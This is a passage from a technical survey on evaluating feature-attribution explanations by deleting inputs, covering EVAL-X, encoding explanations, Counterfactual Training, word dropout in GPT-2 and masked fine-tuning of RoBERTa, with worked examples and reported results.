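The sum now runs over the labels. H(p), the entropy of the labels, measures how unpredictable they are given x_S and does not depend on the classifier. KL(p ‖ q), the same divergence that measures missingness bias, is zero only when q equals p. The best possible classifier therefore returns p(y | x_S), the probability of the class given the visible features.

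The derivation fails if the masks depend on the input. The inputs that share a mask are then no longer a random sample, so the best prediction becomes the probability of the class given both the visible values and the fact that the selector produced this mask. Covert and colleagues note that INVASE has this problem.

The classifier must also distinguish a missing feature from a real one. If black stands for "missing" in images of white digits on a black background, the classifier cannot tell a hidden pixel from the background. Covert and colleagues suggest using a value that never occurs in the data, or giving the classifier the mask as an extra input.

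### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains 80 two-word reviews. Sixty read "very good", and 54 of those are positive. The other 20 read "not good", and 3 of those are positive. A classifier that sees both words should predict a positive label with probability 54/60 = 0.90 for "very good" and 3/20 = 0.15 for "not good".

If a random mask hides the first word, all 80 reviews look the same, and 57 of them are positive. A classifier that gives the positive class a probability of q has an average loss of:

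−(57/80) · ln q − (23/80) · ln(1 − q)

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.60 at q = 57/80, or about 0.71. If the classifier kept outputting 0.90, as it does for "very good", the loss would be 0.74.

Deleting "very" from "very good" therefore lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.71, a comprehensiveness of 0.19. Deleting "good" doesn't change the probability, because every review contains "good" and so it carries no evidence about the label. For "not good", the classifier predicts "negative", and deleting "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.85 to 0.29. This is a comprehensiveness of 0.56, so "not" matters more than "very".

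With an ideal classifier of this kind, a deletion measures how much evidence about the label disappears with the word, regardless of how unfamiliar the input looks. The masked prediction is an average over the words that might have been there. Three quarters of the reviews begin with "very" and a quarter with "not", so the prediction is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.71. It is not a prediction for a review that consists only of the word "good", which the dataset doesn't contain.

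The example also shows how a mask can leak the word it hides. Suppose an explanation hides the first word only when it is "not". In these inputs, the first word is hidden only in "not good" reviews, so a network retrained on them learns to predict 0.15 when the first word is hidden. EVAL-X still predicts 0.71, because its random masks hid "very" as often as "not".

The ideal classifier labels 60 of the 80 intact reviews positive. When a mask hides the first word, it labels all 80 positive, because its predicted probability of a positive label is then 0.71, which is above one half. So even the ideal classifier has a missingness bias of ln(80/60), or about 0.29.

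### Training on labels or on the model's outputs

EVAL-X learns from the true labels, so it measures evidence in the data. Hase and colleagues object that it is not the model people want explained. To test explanations of the task model, a tester can train a surrogate to reproduce that model's outputs instead of the labels.

Some attribution methods need such a surrogate to compute their scores. A feature's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the model's output when the feature is added to a set of visible features, taken over all possible sets. Computing it requires the model's outputs for many partial inputs, and most models give unreliable outputs for these.

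Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, therefore train a surrogate before they train the network that estimates Shapley values. The task model f receives the intact input, the surrogate g receives the same input with random features masked, and training minimises:

E[ KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S) ) ]

By the same reasoning as for labels, the best surrogate returns E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], the task model's average output over all inputs that share the visible features.

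The two kinds of target can lead to different conclusions about a feature. Suppose a task model ignores the first word and gives every review in the example a 0.71 probability of being positive. A surrogate trained on its outputs gives 0.71 whether or not the first word is visible, so deleting "very" correctly has no effect. The output of a surrogate trained on the labels drops from 0.90 to 0.71 when "very" is deleted, so the word appears to matter even though the task model never used it. If the task model instead gave the correct probabilities of 0.90 and 0.15, the two surrogates would agree.

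Training on the model's outputs doesn't remove the problem of redundant features. In the earlier X-ray example, each image has a hospital tag in both corners, and the task model reads only the left one. When a tester masks the left tag, the surrogate can still predict the task model's original answer from the right one, so its output does not change. Jethani and colleagues accept this because they want explanations to reflect the information a feature communicates rather than the model's algebraic dependence on it. That is a reasonable aim, but it differs from measuring what the model relies on, which in this case is only the left tag.

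Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, applied the approach to images. They fine-tuned a copy of a vision transformer to match the original's outputs while blocking attention to random patches, then trained a second network, ViT Shapley, to estimate Shapley values from the copy. They also used the copy for deletion tests on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence, and lower is better:

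| Attribution method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 |
| Plain gradient | 0.808 |
| GradCAM | 0.937 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.942 |
| VarGrad | 0.946 |
| Random order | 0.951 |

VarGrad did far better than the plain gradient when Hooker and colleagues ranked them with ROAR, but here it did much worse and was no better than a random order. The change of test may not be the only reason, since Hooker and colleagues removed single pixels and used a ResNet-50, while Covert and colleagues removed whole patches and used a transformer. ViT Shapley's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because it learned from the same surrogate used to score it.

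Covert and colleagues then measured accuracy instead of confidence and varied the scoring model. ViT Shapley lowered accuracy fastest with the fine-tuned copy, and also with a separate evaluator trained on the labels, as in EVAL-X. But when they retrained networks on each method's own masks, as in ROAR, several methods overtook ViT Shapley. They suspected that the positions of the missing patches revealed the class, so they retrained again without position information. ViT Shapley then regained its lead when few patches were deleted.

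In this experiment, the ranking depended more on whether the training masks were random or based on explanations than on whether the classifier was trained to predict the labels or the task model's outputs. This is unsurprising because the dataset has ten easily distinguished classes, so a good model's outputs nearly match the labels. The choice of target would matter more for a task model that makes many mistakes.

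### Why random masks may not prepare the evaluator

The derivation describes a classifier that is perfect for every mask, and real training cannot produce one. A single network has to replace a separate classifier for every subset of features. With 11 features there are 2,048 subsets, and with the 784 pixels of a digit image there are about 10^236, of which training can cover only a tiny fraction. The network therefore has to generalise from the masks it was trained on. Its capacity is also limited, and errors on rare masks add almost nothing to the average loss, so training does little to correct them.

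The masks that explanations produce are often rare in training. Keeping each of 784 pixels with probability 0.5 leaves an average of 392 visible, with a standard deviation of 14, so nearly all training masks leave between 350 and 434 pixels visible. L2X's explanations left only one visible. The evaluator was effectively never trained on such inputs, so its 11.4% accuracy is an out-of-distribution result. L2X's low score is surely right, since one pixel cannot identify a digit, but the scores of less extreme explanations are harder to trust.

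Covert and colleagues recommend first drawing the number of visible features uniformly, from none to all, and then choosing that many features at random. This way, nearly empty and nearly complete images appear as often as half-empty ones. ViT Shapley's surrogate used this scheme.

But the arrangement of the patches still differs. The transformer divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid, and a good explanation might mark an object that fills a 5 × 5 block. If a random mask removes 25 of the 196 patches, the chance that they form such a block anywhere in the grid is less than one in 10^29, so the surrogate almost never trains on such a gap.

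Poor estimates have distorted a published evaluation. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cite an experiment on retina photographs in which explanations that kept only part of the image scored higher than the full image. They attribute this to errors in the evaluator's estimates. If the probabilities were exact, the data processing inequality would rule out such a result for an explanation computed from the image alone. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves this, and also proves that an explanation can score higher than the full input if the method that produces it has access to the true label.

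Jethani and colleagues checked how accurate their evaluator was on artificial data with 11 features. They trained 2,048 separate models for each of three datasets, one for every subset, and treated these as the ground truth. They then scored each explanation method with the evaluator and with the separate models. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. These are the results for the dataset with the largest differences:

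| Method | EVAL-X | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.774 | 0.798 |
| BASE-X | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| L2X | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| INVASE | 0.740 | 0.767 |

EVAL-X gave lower scores in every comparison, by up to 0.027 on this dataset and by no more than 0.005 on the other two. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the differences are small and the trend among the methods stays the same. This is mostly true, and REAL-X came first on all three datasets. But L2X and INVASE swap ranks, so EVAL-X can get the order wrong when two methods are close.

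The check was also an easy one, because with 10,000 training examples, a single pass through the data presents each of the 2,048 subsets about five times. A tester cannot repeat it for photographs, because training a model for every subset is impossible. A more modest precaution is to check whether each masked input still resembles the model's training data, as the later MaSF test does.

### Raising the scores without better explanations

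Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this applies to comprehensiveness, sufficiency and EVAL-X.

Comprehensiveness scores can be raised artificially because masked inputs are easy to recognise. In one experiment, a program wrapped around a text classifier detected whether a film review was intact, contained only the explanation, or lacked it. For an intact review, the program returned the classifier's normal prediction. When the explanation was missing, it gave the original class a probability of zero. This raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 and that of random explanations from 0.01 to 0.65, without changing the predictions or explanations for intact reviews.

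This trick does not work on EVAL-X, because the tester trains the evaluator and a developer cannot tamper with it. Hsia and colleagues changed the explanations instead. They counted how often each word appears in positive and in negative reviews. For each new review, they took the classifier's predicted label and selected the review's words that were most typical of that label. They used no other information about the classifier.

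The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. Given only these words, EVAL-X reached 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with 10 and 92.4% with 100. Hsia and colleagues count an explanation as caught if EVAL-X's accuracy is more than 10% below the classifier's, so explanations of 10 or more words were not caught.

They also chose words by querying the evaluator. With access to it, they could match the classifier's accuracy exactly by picking any single word in the review that made the evaluator return the predicted label. Without access, they trained four imitations on the same data and used their votes to choose words. The real evaluator was then 84.0% accurate with one word, 80.0% with 10 and 91.0% with 100.

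These results show that a high EVAL-X score doesn't make an explanation faithful to the task model. They are a weaker objection to using EVAL-X to measure evidence about the label. A word such as "superb" is more common in positive reviews, so a high score for it is correct. The selection can still mislead. If a review calls the acting superb and the script dreadful, and the classifier predicts "positive", the counting method will pick "superb" and leave out "dreadful", and nothing in the evaluator's input will show that the selection was one-sided.

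### A stricter test for encoding

Puli and colleagues, who include one of the developers of EVAL-X, replied with a formal definition of encoding. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected adds information about the label beyond the values of those features. In symbols, for any S selected with nonzero probability, the explanation encodes when p(y | x_S, S selected) differs from p(y | x_S).

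They prove that only an explanation that doesn't encode can get the best possible EVAL-X score. To reach that score, the selected values must predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of features can't add any information about the label. The proof applies to the average log-probability of the true label, a stricter score than the accuracy that Hsia and colleagues matched.

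Below the maximum, however, an encoding explanation can beat an honest one. Puli and colleagues show this with three coin flips, A, B and C, each 0 or 1. If C is 1, the label equals A with probability 0.9, and if C is 0, it equals B with probability 0.9. An encoding explanation checks C, selects whichever of A and B matters, and leaves C out. The exact scores, where higher is better, are:

| Selected features | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
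|---|---|---|
| C, and whichever of A and B matters | No | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of A and B matters | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always A | No | −0.61 |
| Always C | No | −0.69 |

If an explanation may select only one feature, the encoding one wins. Such limits are common, because people want short explanations.

Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is proportional to the information that the selection gives about the label beyond what the selected values give. They tested it on composite images in which a colour on the left determined which of two animal pictures on the right set the label. One encoding explanation chose the single patch that best supported the prediction, much as Hsia and colleagues chose words by querying the evaluator. It scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, while a non-encoding explanation that always showed the same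 patch scored −0.61. The penalty lowered the encoding explanation's score to −1.30 and left the other score unchanged.

REAL-X failed this test. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, on every image it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour. Training the predictor on random masks prevented the kind of code that L2X used, but the selector could still use a feature and leave it out of the explanation.

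STRIPE-X needs another trained model to estimate the penalty, which adds a source of error. If the penalty has a large weight, a poor estimate can give a low score to an explanation that doesn't encode, and if the weight is small, some encoding explanations still score well. SUWR, a method from *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), instead prevents encoding during selection. It selects features step by step, using only the values it has already revealed. It cannot drop a feature once it has selected it, so its explanations are sometimes longer than necessary.

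## Counterfactual Training of text classifiers

EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues instead add masked inputs to the task model's own training data, so a developer can deploy the same model that is used in the deletion test. They call this *Counterfactual Training* because they call any input with words removed a counterfactual.

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a newer, different method. It deals with counterfactual explanations, which list small changes to an input that would have changed the decision. For a rejected loan applicant, one such change might be a lower debt. The method trains classifiers so that the suggested changes are realistic and within the applicant's power, and it doesn't mask any features.

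### The argument from social misalignment

Hooker and colleagues objected that a deletion test cannot distinguish the effect of losing evidence from the effect of unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues think this objection fails when the aim is to explain one particular trained model. Their clearest statement of the argument is in the slides for a conference talk, Hase, Xie and Bansal's *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Finding Feature Importance* (2021). The tester gives the same model two inputs that differ only in the removed words, so the removal must have caused the drop in confidence. They argue that a model familiar with masked inputs might have kept its prediction, but would be a different model, trained on different data.

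This is right when the model and the method of removing words are both fixed. But the tester also chooses the method, and BERT loses much more accuracy when words are replaced with zeros than when the same words are replaced with mask tokens. So even for one model, it can remain unclear how much of a drop comes from the missing word and how much from its replacement.

Hase and colleagues instead attribute the problem to a mismatch between what an explanation contains and what people take it to mean. The idea comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which examines text models that pair a selector with a predictor, as L2X does. The predictor sees only the selected words, so they are a faithful explanation in a strict sense, and users will assume that their meaning led to the prediction. But when Jacovi and Goldberg trained another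 network to guess such a model's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone, it was right 69% of the time on film reviews, compared with 50% for chance. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but the usual definition of faithfulness doesn't rule it out.

Hase and colleagues call an explanation *socially misaligned* when it does not convey the kind of information people expect from it. People expect a deletion test to reflect how the model learned to treat words as evidence. But ordinary training does not constrain how a classifier responds to masked text, so its response depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and on the *model prior*, the tendencies a network has before it learns the task.

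The paper's example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, such as "good" (positive) and "gross" (negative). To compute comprehensiveness, the tester replaces the input's only word with a mask token. BERT's original training on general text included mask tokens, but none had a sentiment label, so the classifier did not learn its output for the mask from the dictionary.

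Suppose, with invented numbers, that two such classifiers with different seeds both give "good" a 0.98 probability of being positive and "gross" a 0.97 probability of being negative. They differ only in their response to the mask:

| Classifier | Probability of "positive" for a mask | Comprehensiveness of "good" | Comprehensiveness of "gross" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Seed 2 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
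| With masked inputs in training | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The first two classifiers agree on both words, but "good" seems to have little effect on the output of one and has a large effect on the output of the other. If half the words in the dictionary are positive, a classifier that also trains on masks learns to output 0.50, as the conditional-probability result for random masks predicts.

### How much the seed and the model prior matter

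In the example, the seed changes the size of a score but cannot change the ranking, because a text of one word has only one possible ranking. The two scores in each row of the table add up to 0.95, so the seed only shifts importance from one class to the other. In a longer text, the ranking of the words could also change if different partly masked versions moved the output by different arbitrary amounts.

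There is good evidence that the model prior affects deletion tests. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran a deletion test on classifiers that had never learned their task. They kept the pretrained language model and gave random weights to the layers on top. They replaced words with an "unknown" token, highest-ranked first, until the prediction changed. With BERT on film-review sentences, deleting words in the order ranked by KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking words, changed the prediction after about half as many deletions as a random order.

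KernelSHAP's explanations of these networks were probably correct, since a network with random top layers still responds to some words more than others. But the network hadn't learned to use those words as evidence. A deletion test can therefore give a high score to an explanation that accurately describes only the model prior, as Hase and colleagues warn.

Zafar and colleagues also compared pairs of trained classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the top layers, and these results are less favourable to their argument. For texts where both classifiers made the same prediction, the researchers took the top quarter of words from each attribution and divided the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. Averaged over four datasets and four kinds of model, this ratio was 0.65 for KernelSHAP and 0.68 for the plain gradient, so the two classifiers shared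 about four fifths of their top words with either method.

KernelSHAP depends on masked inputs, while the plain gradient uses only the intact text. If strange inputs were the main reason that seeds matter, KernelSHAP should have varied much more than the plain gradient. Integrated gradients, which also uses artificial inputs, did vary more, with a ratio of 0.56, so the evidence is mixed.

Later work also found that explanations vary between training seeds when nothing is deleted from the input. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per task with different seeds and explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network. When one class always contained the name "John" and the other always contained "James", the attributions were nearly identical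 across models. When the absence of "John" was the only sign of the other class, the average correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. Attributions were also less stable for separating news from opinion than for separating astrophysics from mathematics abstracts, where the vocabulary differs more between classes. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that the starting weights have only a limited effect, though a larger one for longer sentences.

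Some of this variation is legitimate, because two classifiers with the same accuracy may rely on different words, and faithful attributions should then differ. Counterfactual Training is meant to remove only the arbitrary reactions to masked text, and Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that it entirely removes the influence of the seed and the model prior. If their argument is right, attributions that depend on masking should agree more across seeds after Counterfactual Training, while gradients on intact text should change less. Training classifiers from several seeds, with and without masked copies, would test this.

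What counts as misaligned also depends on the user's purpose. A company that runs a classifier on badly scanned letters wants to know how its current model reacts to missing words, even if a different random seed could have led to a different reaction. For this purpose, an ordinary deletion test on a model trained without random masking is better.

Hsia and colleagues object that remedies such as ROAR fix an obvious flaw without a positive argument that the resulting scores are useful. The social-misalignment argument partly provides one, on the grounds that a score should reflect learned evidence, and gives a reason why training on masked inputs brings the score closer to that evidence.

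### The training recipe

Counterfactual Training changes each training step as follows:

1. Take a batch of texts with their labels.
2. Make one copy of each text that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Remove the other tokens with the operator that the deletion test will use.
4. Give each copy the label of the original text and add it to the batch, which doubles in size.
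5. Update the model, giving both halves equal weight.

With x for the intact text, x_S for the masked copy, y for the label and ℓ for the usual classification loss, the training loss is:

L = ½ · E[ ℓ( f(x), y ) ] + ½ · E[ ℓ( f(x_S), y ) ]

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary text. EVAL-X doesn't need such a term, because nobody deploys the evaluator.

Each masked copy keeps its original label, even when the words that justified the label are gone. A positive review cut down to "a", "the" and "of" still counts as positive. Because negative reviews leave the same remnants, the model does best by giving both classes a middling probability. Using a separate "no evidence" label would require someone to decide for every copy whether enough evidence was left.

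Ideally, the training masks would come from the explanations that the tester later evaluates. Hase and colleagues use random masks because an explanation can take 1,000 or more passes through the model. Explaining 10,000 training texts would then take at least 10 million passes, and the explanations would become outdated as the model changed. Masks from explanations could also reveal the label, as they do in ROAR.

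The randomly masked training copies match the sufficiency test better than the comprehensiveness test. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, texts average about 24 tokens. The training copies of such a text keep about 1, 2, 5 or 12 tokens, as do the inputs for the sufficiency test. The comprehensiveness test removes 1, 2, 5 or 12 tokens, which leaves 23, 22, 19 or 12, so three of its four inputs contain more tokens than any masked copy in training. The model probably copes with these inputs, since they lie between the half-masked copies and the intact texts, but they are not strictly in-distribution. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) later covered this range by drawing the masking rate from anywhere between 0% and 100%.

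### The comparison of removal operators

Hase and colleagues compared the four text operators and marginalizing before scoring any explanations. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from SNLI and 10,000 from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, with ten seeds for each setting. They recommend blocked attention and the mask token for a model without Counterfactual Training because these two reduced accuracy the least.

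The comparison is slightly unfair to marginalizing, because its prediction for each text came from a single mask, while the other operators' predictions were majority votes over ten random masks. If a model judges a sentence's sentiment correctly under seven of ten masks, the majority vote is correct, but a single mask picked at random from the ten gives the correct answer only 70% of the time. When most masks leave the prediction correct, voting therefore makes an operator seem to reduce accuracy less than it does.

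Marginalizing also has a weakness that accuracy does not measure, which is that the language model supplying the replacements may put the deleted word back. *Double Trouble* (2021) reports that BERT correctly predicted a missing word about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time on three text datasets. When the deleted word is restored, the classifier receives the original text and its confidence stays high, even if the word was essential to the prediction.

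Hase and colleagues then repeated the test with Counterfactual Training, for BERT on SNLI and four of the operators. This training raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. Both versions of BERT saw equally incomplete texts, so the ordinary version must have been making poor use of the words that were left.

They conclude that Counterfactual Training matters much more than the choice of operator. The results support this only roughly, because 22.9 points is the largest gain on SNLI, while the 10.45-point gap between the mask token and zeroed words comes from SST-2. A developer who adopts the method still has to choose an operator and use it in both training and testing.

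Counterfactual training lowered ordinary accuracy slightly, by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. This figure compares the best seed on each dataset, so it only roughly predicts what a developer with one training run should expect. The loss on a single task could also be larger than the average.

### How the scores and rankings moved

In the main experiment, Hase and colleagues scored explanations on both kinds of model, using SNLI, SST-2 and four datasets in which the model answers a question or checks a claim against a document. They removed words by blocking attention to them, and never removed the question.

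Some of the methods are ordinary attribution methods, such as LIME and integrated gradients. The others search directly for a good set of words. Random Search tries random sets and keeps the one with the best score. Taylor Search uses gradients to estimate which changes to the set would improve the score. Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues introduce, starts from ten random sets, repeatedly swaps a word in the set for one outside it, and keeps a swap if it beats the best score so far. Every method had the same limit of 1,000 passes through the model per explanation.

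These are two of the sufficiency scores on SNLI, in percentage points of confidence lost, where lower is better:

| Method | Ordinary model | With Counterfactual Training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | +7.08 |
| Taylor Search | 6.91 | 28.00 | +21.09 |

On the ordinary model, Taylor Search led LIME by 13 points. With Counterfactual Training, LIME was 0.92 points ahead, but the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. Taylor Search therefore lost its lead, but the result doesn't show that LIME is now better. LIME also swapped ranks with Anchors, a method that searches for a few words that keep the prediction the same whatever the other words are. The intervals for those two methods do not overlap, so this swap is stronger evidence that masked training can reverse a ranking.

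On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, LIME moved from below Random Search to above it on comprehensiveness. With this many methods, datasets and scores, a few close pairs would swap ranks by chance, so this reversal means little by itself.

Taylor Search probably collapsed because it was exploiting the ordinary model's arbitrary behaviour. An ordinary classifier may be very confident about some meaningless sets of two or three words, and a search that optimises the score will find them. After Counterfactual Training, the model has been trained on thousands of such remnants with conflicting labels and is no longer confident about them. LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs on many partly deleted texts at once, so a few odd outputs affect it less.

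Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were often much worse with Counterfactual Training, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models have inflated scores. This is convincing for sufficiency, because a model that has learned how little two words reveal should be less confident when it sees only two. A fall in comprehensiveness is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the ordinary model was reacting too strongly to missing words or that the new model has learned to rely on other words when the important ones are missing.

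The methods also produced new explanations for each model, so a change in ranking could come from a fairer test, from the model relying on different words, or from both. Scoring each model's explanations on the other model as well would help to separate these two effects.

The top of the ranking changed much less than the middle. Parallel Local Search was the best method in 21 of 24 conditions (six datasets, two scores and two kinds of model), so it won at least nine of the twelve conditions for each kind of model. This is unsurprising because it searches for the words that maximise the score used to evaluate it. For texts of ten tokens or fewer, there are at most 252 sets of any given size, so 1,000 passes are enough to try them all.

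Random Search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A good sufficiency score evidently depends heavily on how many sets a method is allowed to try, so Hase and colleagues are right to insist on equal budgets.

### Accuracy on masked text as a proxy

Hase and colleagues use the loss of accuracy on masked texts to judge how far those texts are from the training data. But accuracy may also fall just because masking has removed the evidence for the label. A review reduced to "a", "the" and "of" gives no clue to its sentiment, so even a model that has seen many such texts should do no better than chance.

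High accuracy can also be misleading, for example on the SNLI dataset. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. This should require both sentences, but *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that is given only the hypothesis and is right 67.0% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses left patterns that hint at the label. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words that a hypothesis-only model most strongly associated with contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

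Training on masked copies strongly pushes a model toward learning these patterns. Suppose a pair has 15 tokens in the premise and 9 in the hypothesis. A copy that keeps 5% of them has about one token left, so the model can't compare the two sentences. A copy that keeps 10% has about two, and the chance that two tokens come from different sentences is (15 × 9)/276, or about one half. If one of the remaining tokens is "not", "contradiction" is the best guess. Part of the gain of up to 22.9 points could therefore come from better guessing.

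This is not a fault in a test of evidence about the label, because "not" does predict contradiction in SNLI. It is more of a problem in a test of how the model reads whole texts. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes an experiment on examples that a hypothesis-only model classifies correctly. When the experimenters edited the rest of the input so that the correct label changed, models trained on full inputs could still predict the new label, despite a strong cue to the old one. The paper also points out that a model trained without the relevant context can only use the cues. Counterfactual Training puts the model close to that position for half of every batch.

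*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that models trained only on intact text may also rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data. So a tester cannot assume that Counterfactual Training introduced every cue the new model uses. Testing the new model and one trained only on intact text with the same kind of edited examples would show whether the masked copies had made a cue more influential on intact text.

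Accuracy would be a fairer measure if the model were compared with one trained only on equally damaged inputs, as Hooker and colleagues did with photographs. Another option is to replace accuracy with a statistical test of whether masked texts are in-distribution for the network, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar later did.

### Word dropout in GPT-2

At about the same time, *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) proposed a very similar remedy for models that generate text. The goal is to find the smallest set of earlier words from which the model still predicts the same next word. In a sentence about the US Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, could predict "constitutionality" from only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". The paper's method, *greedy rationalization*, starts with almost no context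 and repeatedly adds the word that most raises the probability of the prediction, until the prediction becomes the model's top choice.

This requires the model to make sensible predictions from a few scattered words, but GPT-2 was not trained on such inputs. When the only visible word was "the" and it wasn't in the first position, GPT-2's top prediction for the next word was another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it with *word dropout*, which randomly hides earlier words.

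Keeping each of GPT-2's 1,024 positions with probability 0.5 would have left between 464 and 560 words visible 99% of the time. So GPT-2 was given the full context half of the time, and otherwise the number of visible words was drawn uniformly, a method later used with image patches to train ViT Shapley's surrogate. These masks cover every context size, unlike the copies in Counterfactual Training.

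Vafa and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial language for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. Each sequence has 17 random binary digits and a final digit showing whether zeros or ones were in the majority. Given only a single 1, a model should assign a probability of about 0.60 to a majority of ones. When given only a few digits, a model trained on complete sequences alone did not reflect this uncertainty, while one trained with word dropout came close to the correct probabilities. Both models predicted complete sequences equally well. This test is a better check than accuracy because it compares the model's confidence with the amount of evidence left in the input.

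Fine-tuning the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 took 15 hours on one graphics processor. It did not harm predictions from full contexts, and a translation model also kept its quality.

Vafa and colleagues tested the explanations on short passages such as one that mentions Japan, digresses about a dream, and ends just before the word "Tokyo". A good explanation should be short and contain no words from the digression. They compared greedy rationalization with methods that add words in the order of their gradient or attention scores:

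| Method | Words needed, before | Words needed, after | Free of digression, before | Free of digression, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 13.1 | 7.1 | 30% | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 19.5 | 14.5 | 2% | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 20.1 | 16.7 | 3% | 13% |
| Gradient size | 24.8 | 22.5 | 8% | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 34.9 | 28.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 38.4 | 36.9 | 5% | 12% |
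| Gradient × embedding | 41.1 | 38.0 | 0% | 1% |

The seven methods are in the same order by length before and after fine-tuning. When they are ranked by how often they avoid the digression, greedy rationalization stays first, but last-layer attention rises from fourth to second and gradient size falls from second to fourth. These changes depend on few examples, since there are only about 175 passages. As in the experiments of Hase and colleagues, the method that searches for the best score stays first, and the order of the other methods is less stable.

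Masked training made explanations of classifiers score worse, but it made explanations of GPT-2 shorter and so score better. The two kinds of model probably fail differently on sparse input. A classifier chooses among a few labels and can easily be confident in the original one for no good reason, so a few words seem to be enough to recover its prediction. GPT-2 chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and a strange context is more likely to push it towards a wrong one, so it needs more context to recover its prediction. Without masked training, a deletion test may therefore be either too generous or too harsh.

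## Masked fine-tuning of RoBERTa and its in-distribution test

Counterfactual Training uses four fixed masking rates, and Hase and colleagues judged its effect by accuracy, which falls both when an input is unlike the training data and when the evidence has been removed. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (ICML 2024), Madsen and colleagues instead train on every masking rate from 0% to 100%, then use a statistical test to check whether the masked texts resemble the training data. They call the training method *masked fine-tuning* and the resulting classifier a *faithfulness measurable model*, meaning that a tester can run a deletion test on it directly, without a surrogate.

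### The training recipe

RoBERTa's original training on general text already included a mask token, but models of this kind usually train with only 12% or 15% of tokens hidden. A deletion test can hide any share of them. Ordinary fine-tuning also contains no masks, so the model is likely to forget what the token means. Masked fine-tuning addresses both problems:

1. Take a batch of labelled texts.
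2. For every second text, draw a masking rate r between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
3. Replace each token of that text with the mask token with probability r.
4. Leave the other texts whole, keep all the labels, and update the model on the full batch.
5. After each pass through the training data, score the model on two copies of the validation data, one whole and one masked in the same way. Keep the version of the model that does best on both copies together.

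The loss has the same two equally weighted terms as in Counterfactual Training. The difference is in how many tokens the masks hide. For a text of n tokens, the probability of hiding exactly k of them is:

P(k) = ∫₀¹ C(n, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(n−k) dr = 1/(n + 1)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. In a text of 24 tokens, every number of masked tokens from 0 to 24 therefore has the same probability, 4%. Covert and colleagues recommend this uniform scheme. Unlike Counterfactual Training, it includes the lightly masked inputs used in the comprehensiveness test.

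Each text in a batch is either whole or masked, so the batch keeps its original size. The model therefore trains on half as many whole texts per pass, and Madsen and colleagues found that it needed up to about twice as many passes.

Madsen and colleagues argue that with masked fine-tuning, as with Counterfactual Training, the model they measure is the model a developer deploys. The developer adds masks to the one round of fine-tuning that the classifier needs anyway, so users receive the same weights that the deletion test evaluates. This is true if the developer plans for it. But if a company already runs a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned without masks, masked fine-tuning would produce a second model, and the deletion test would again be testing a surrogate. They accept this as a significant limitation.

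### Accuracy on whole and empty texts

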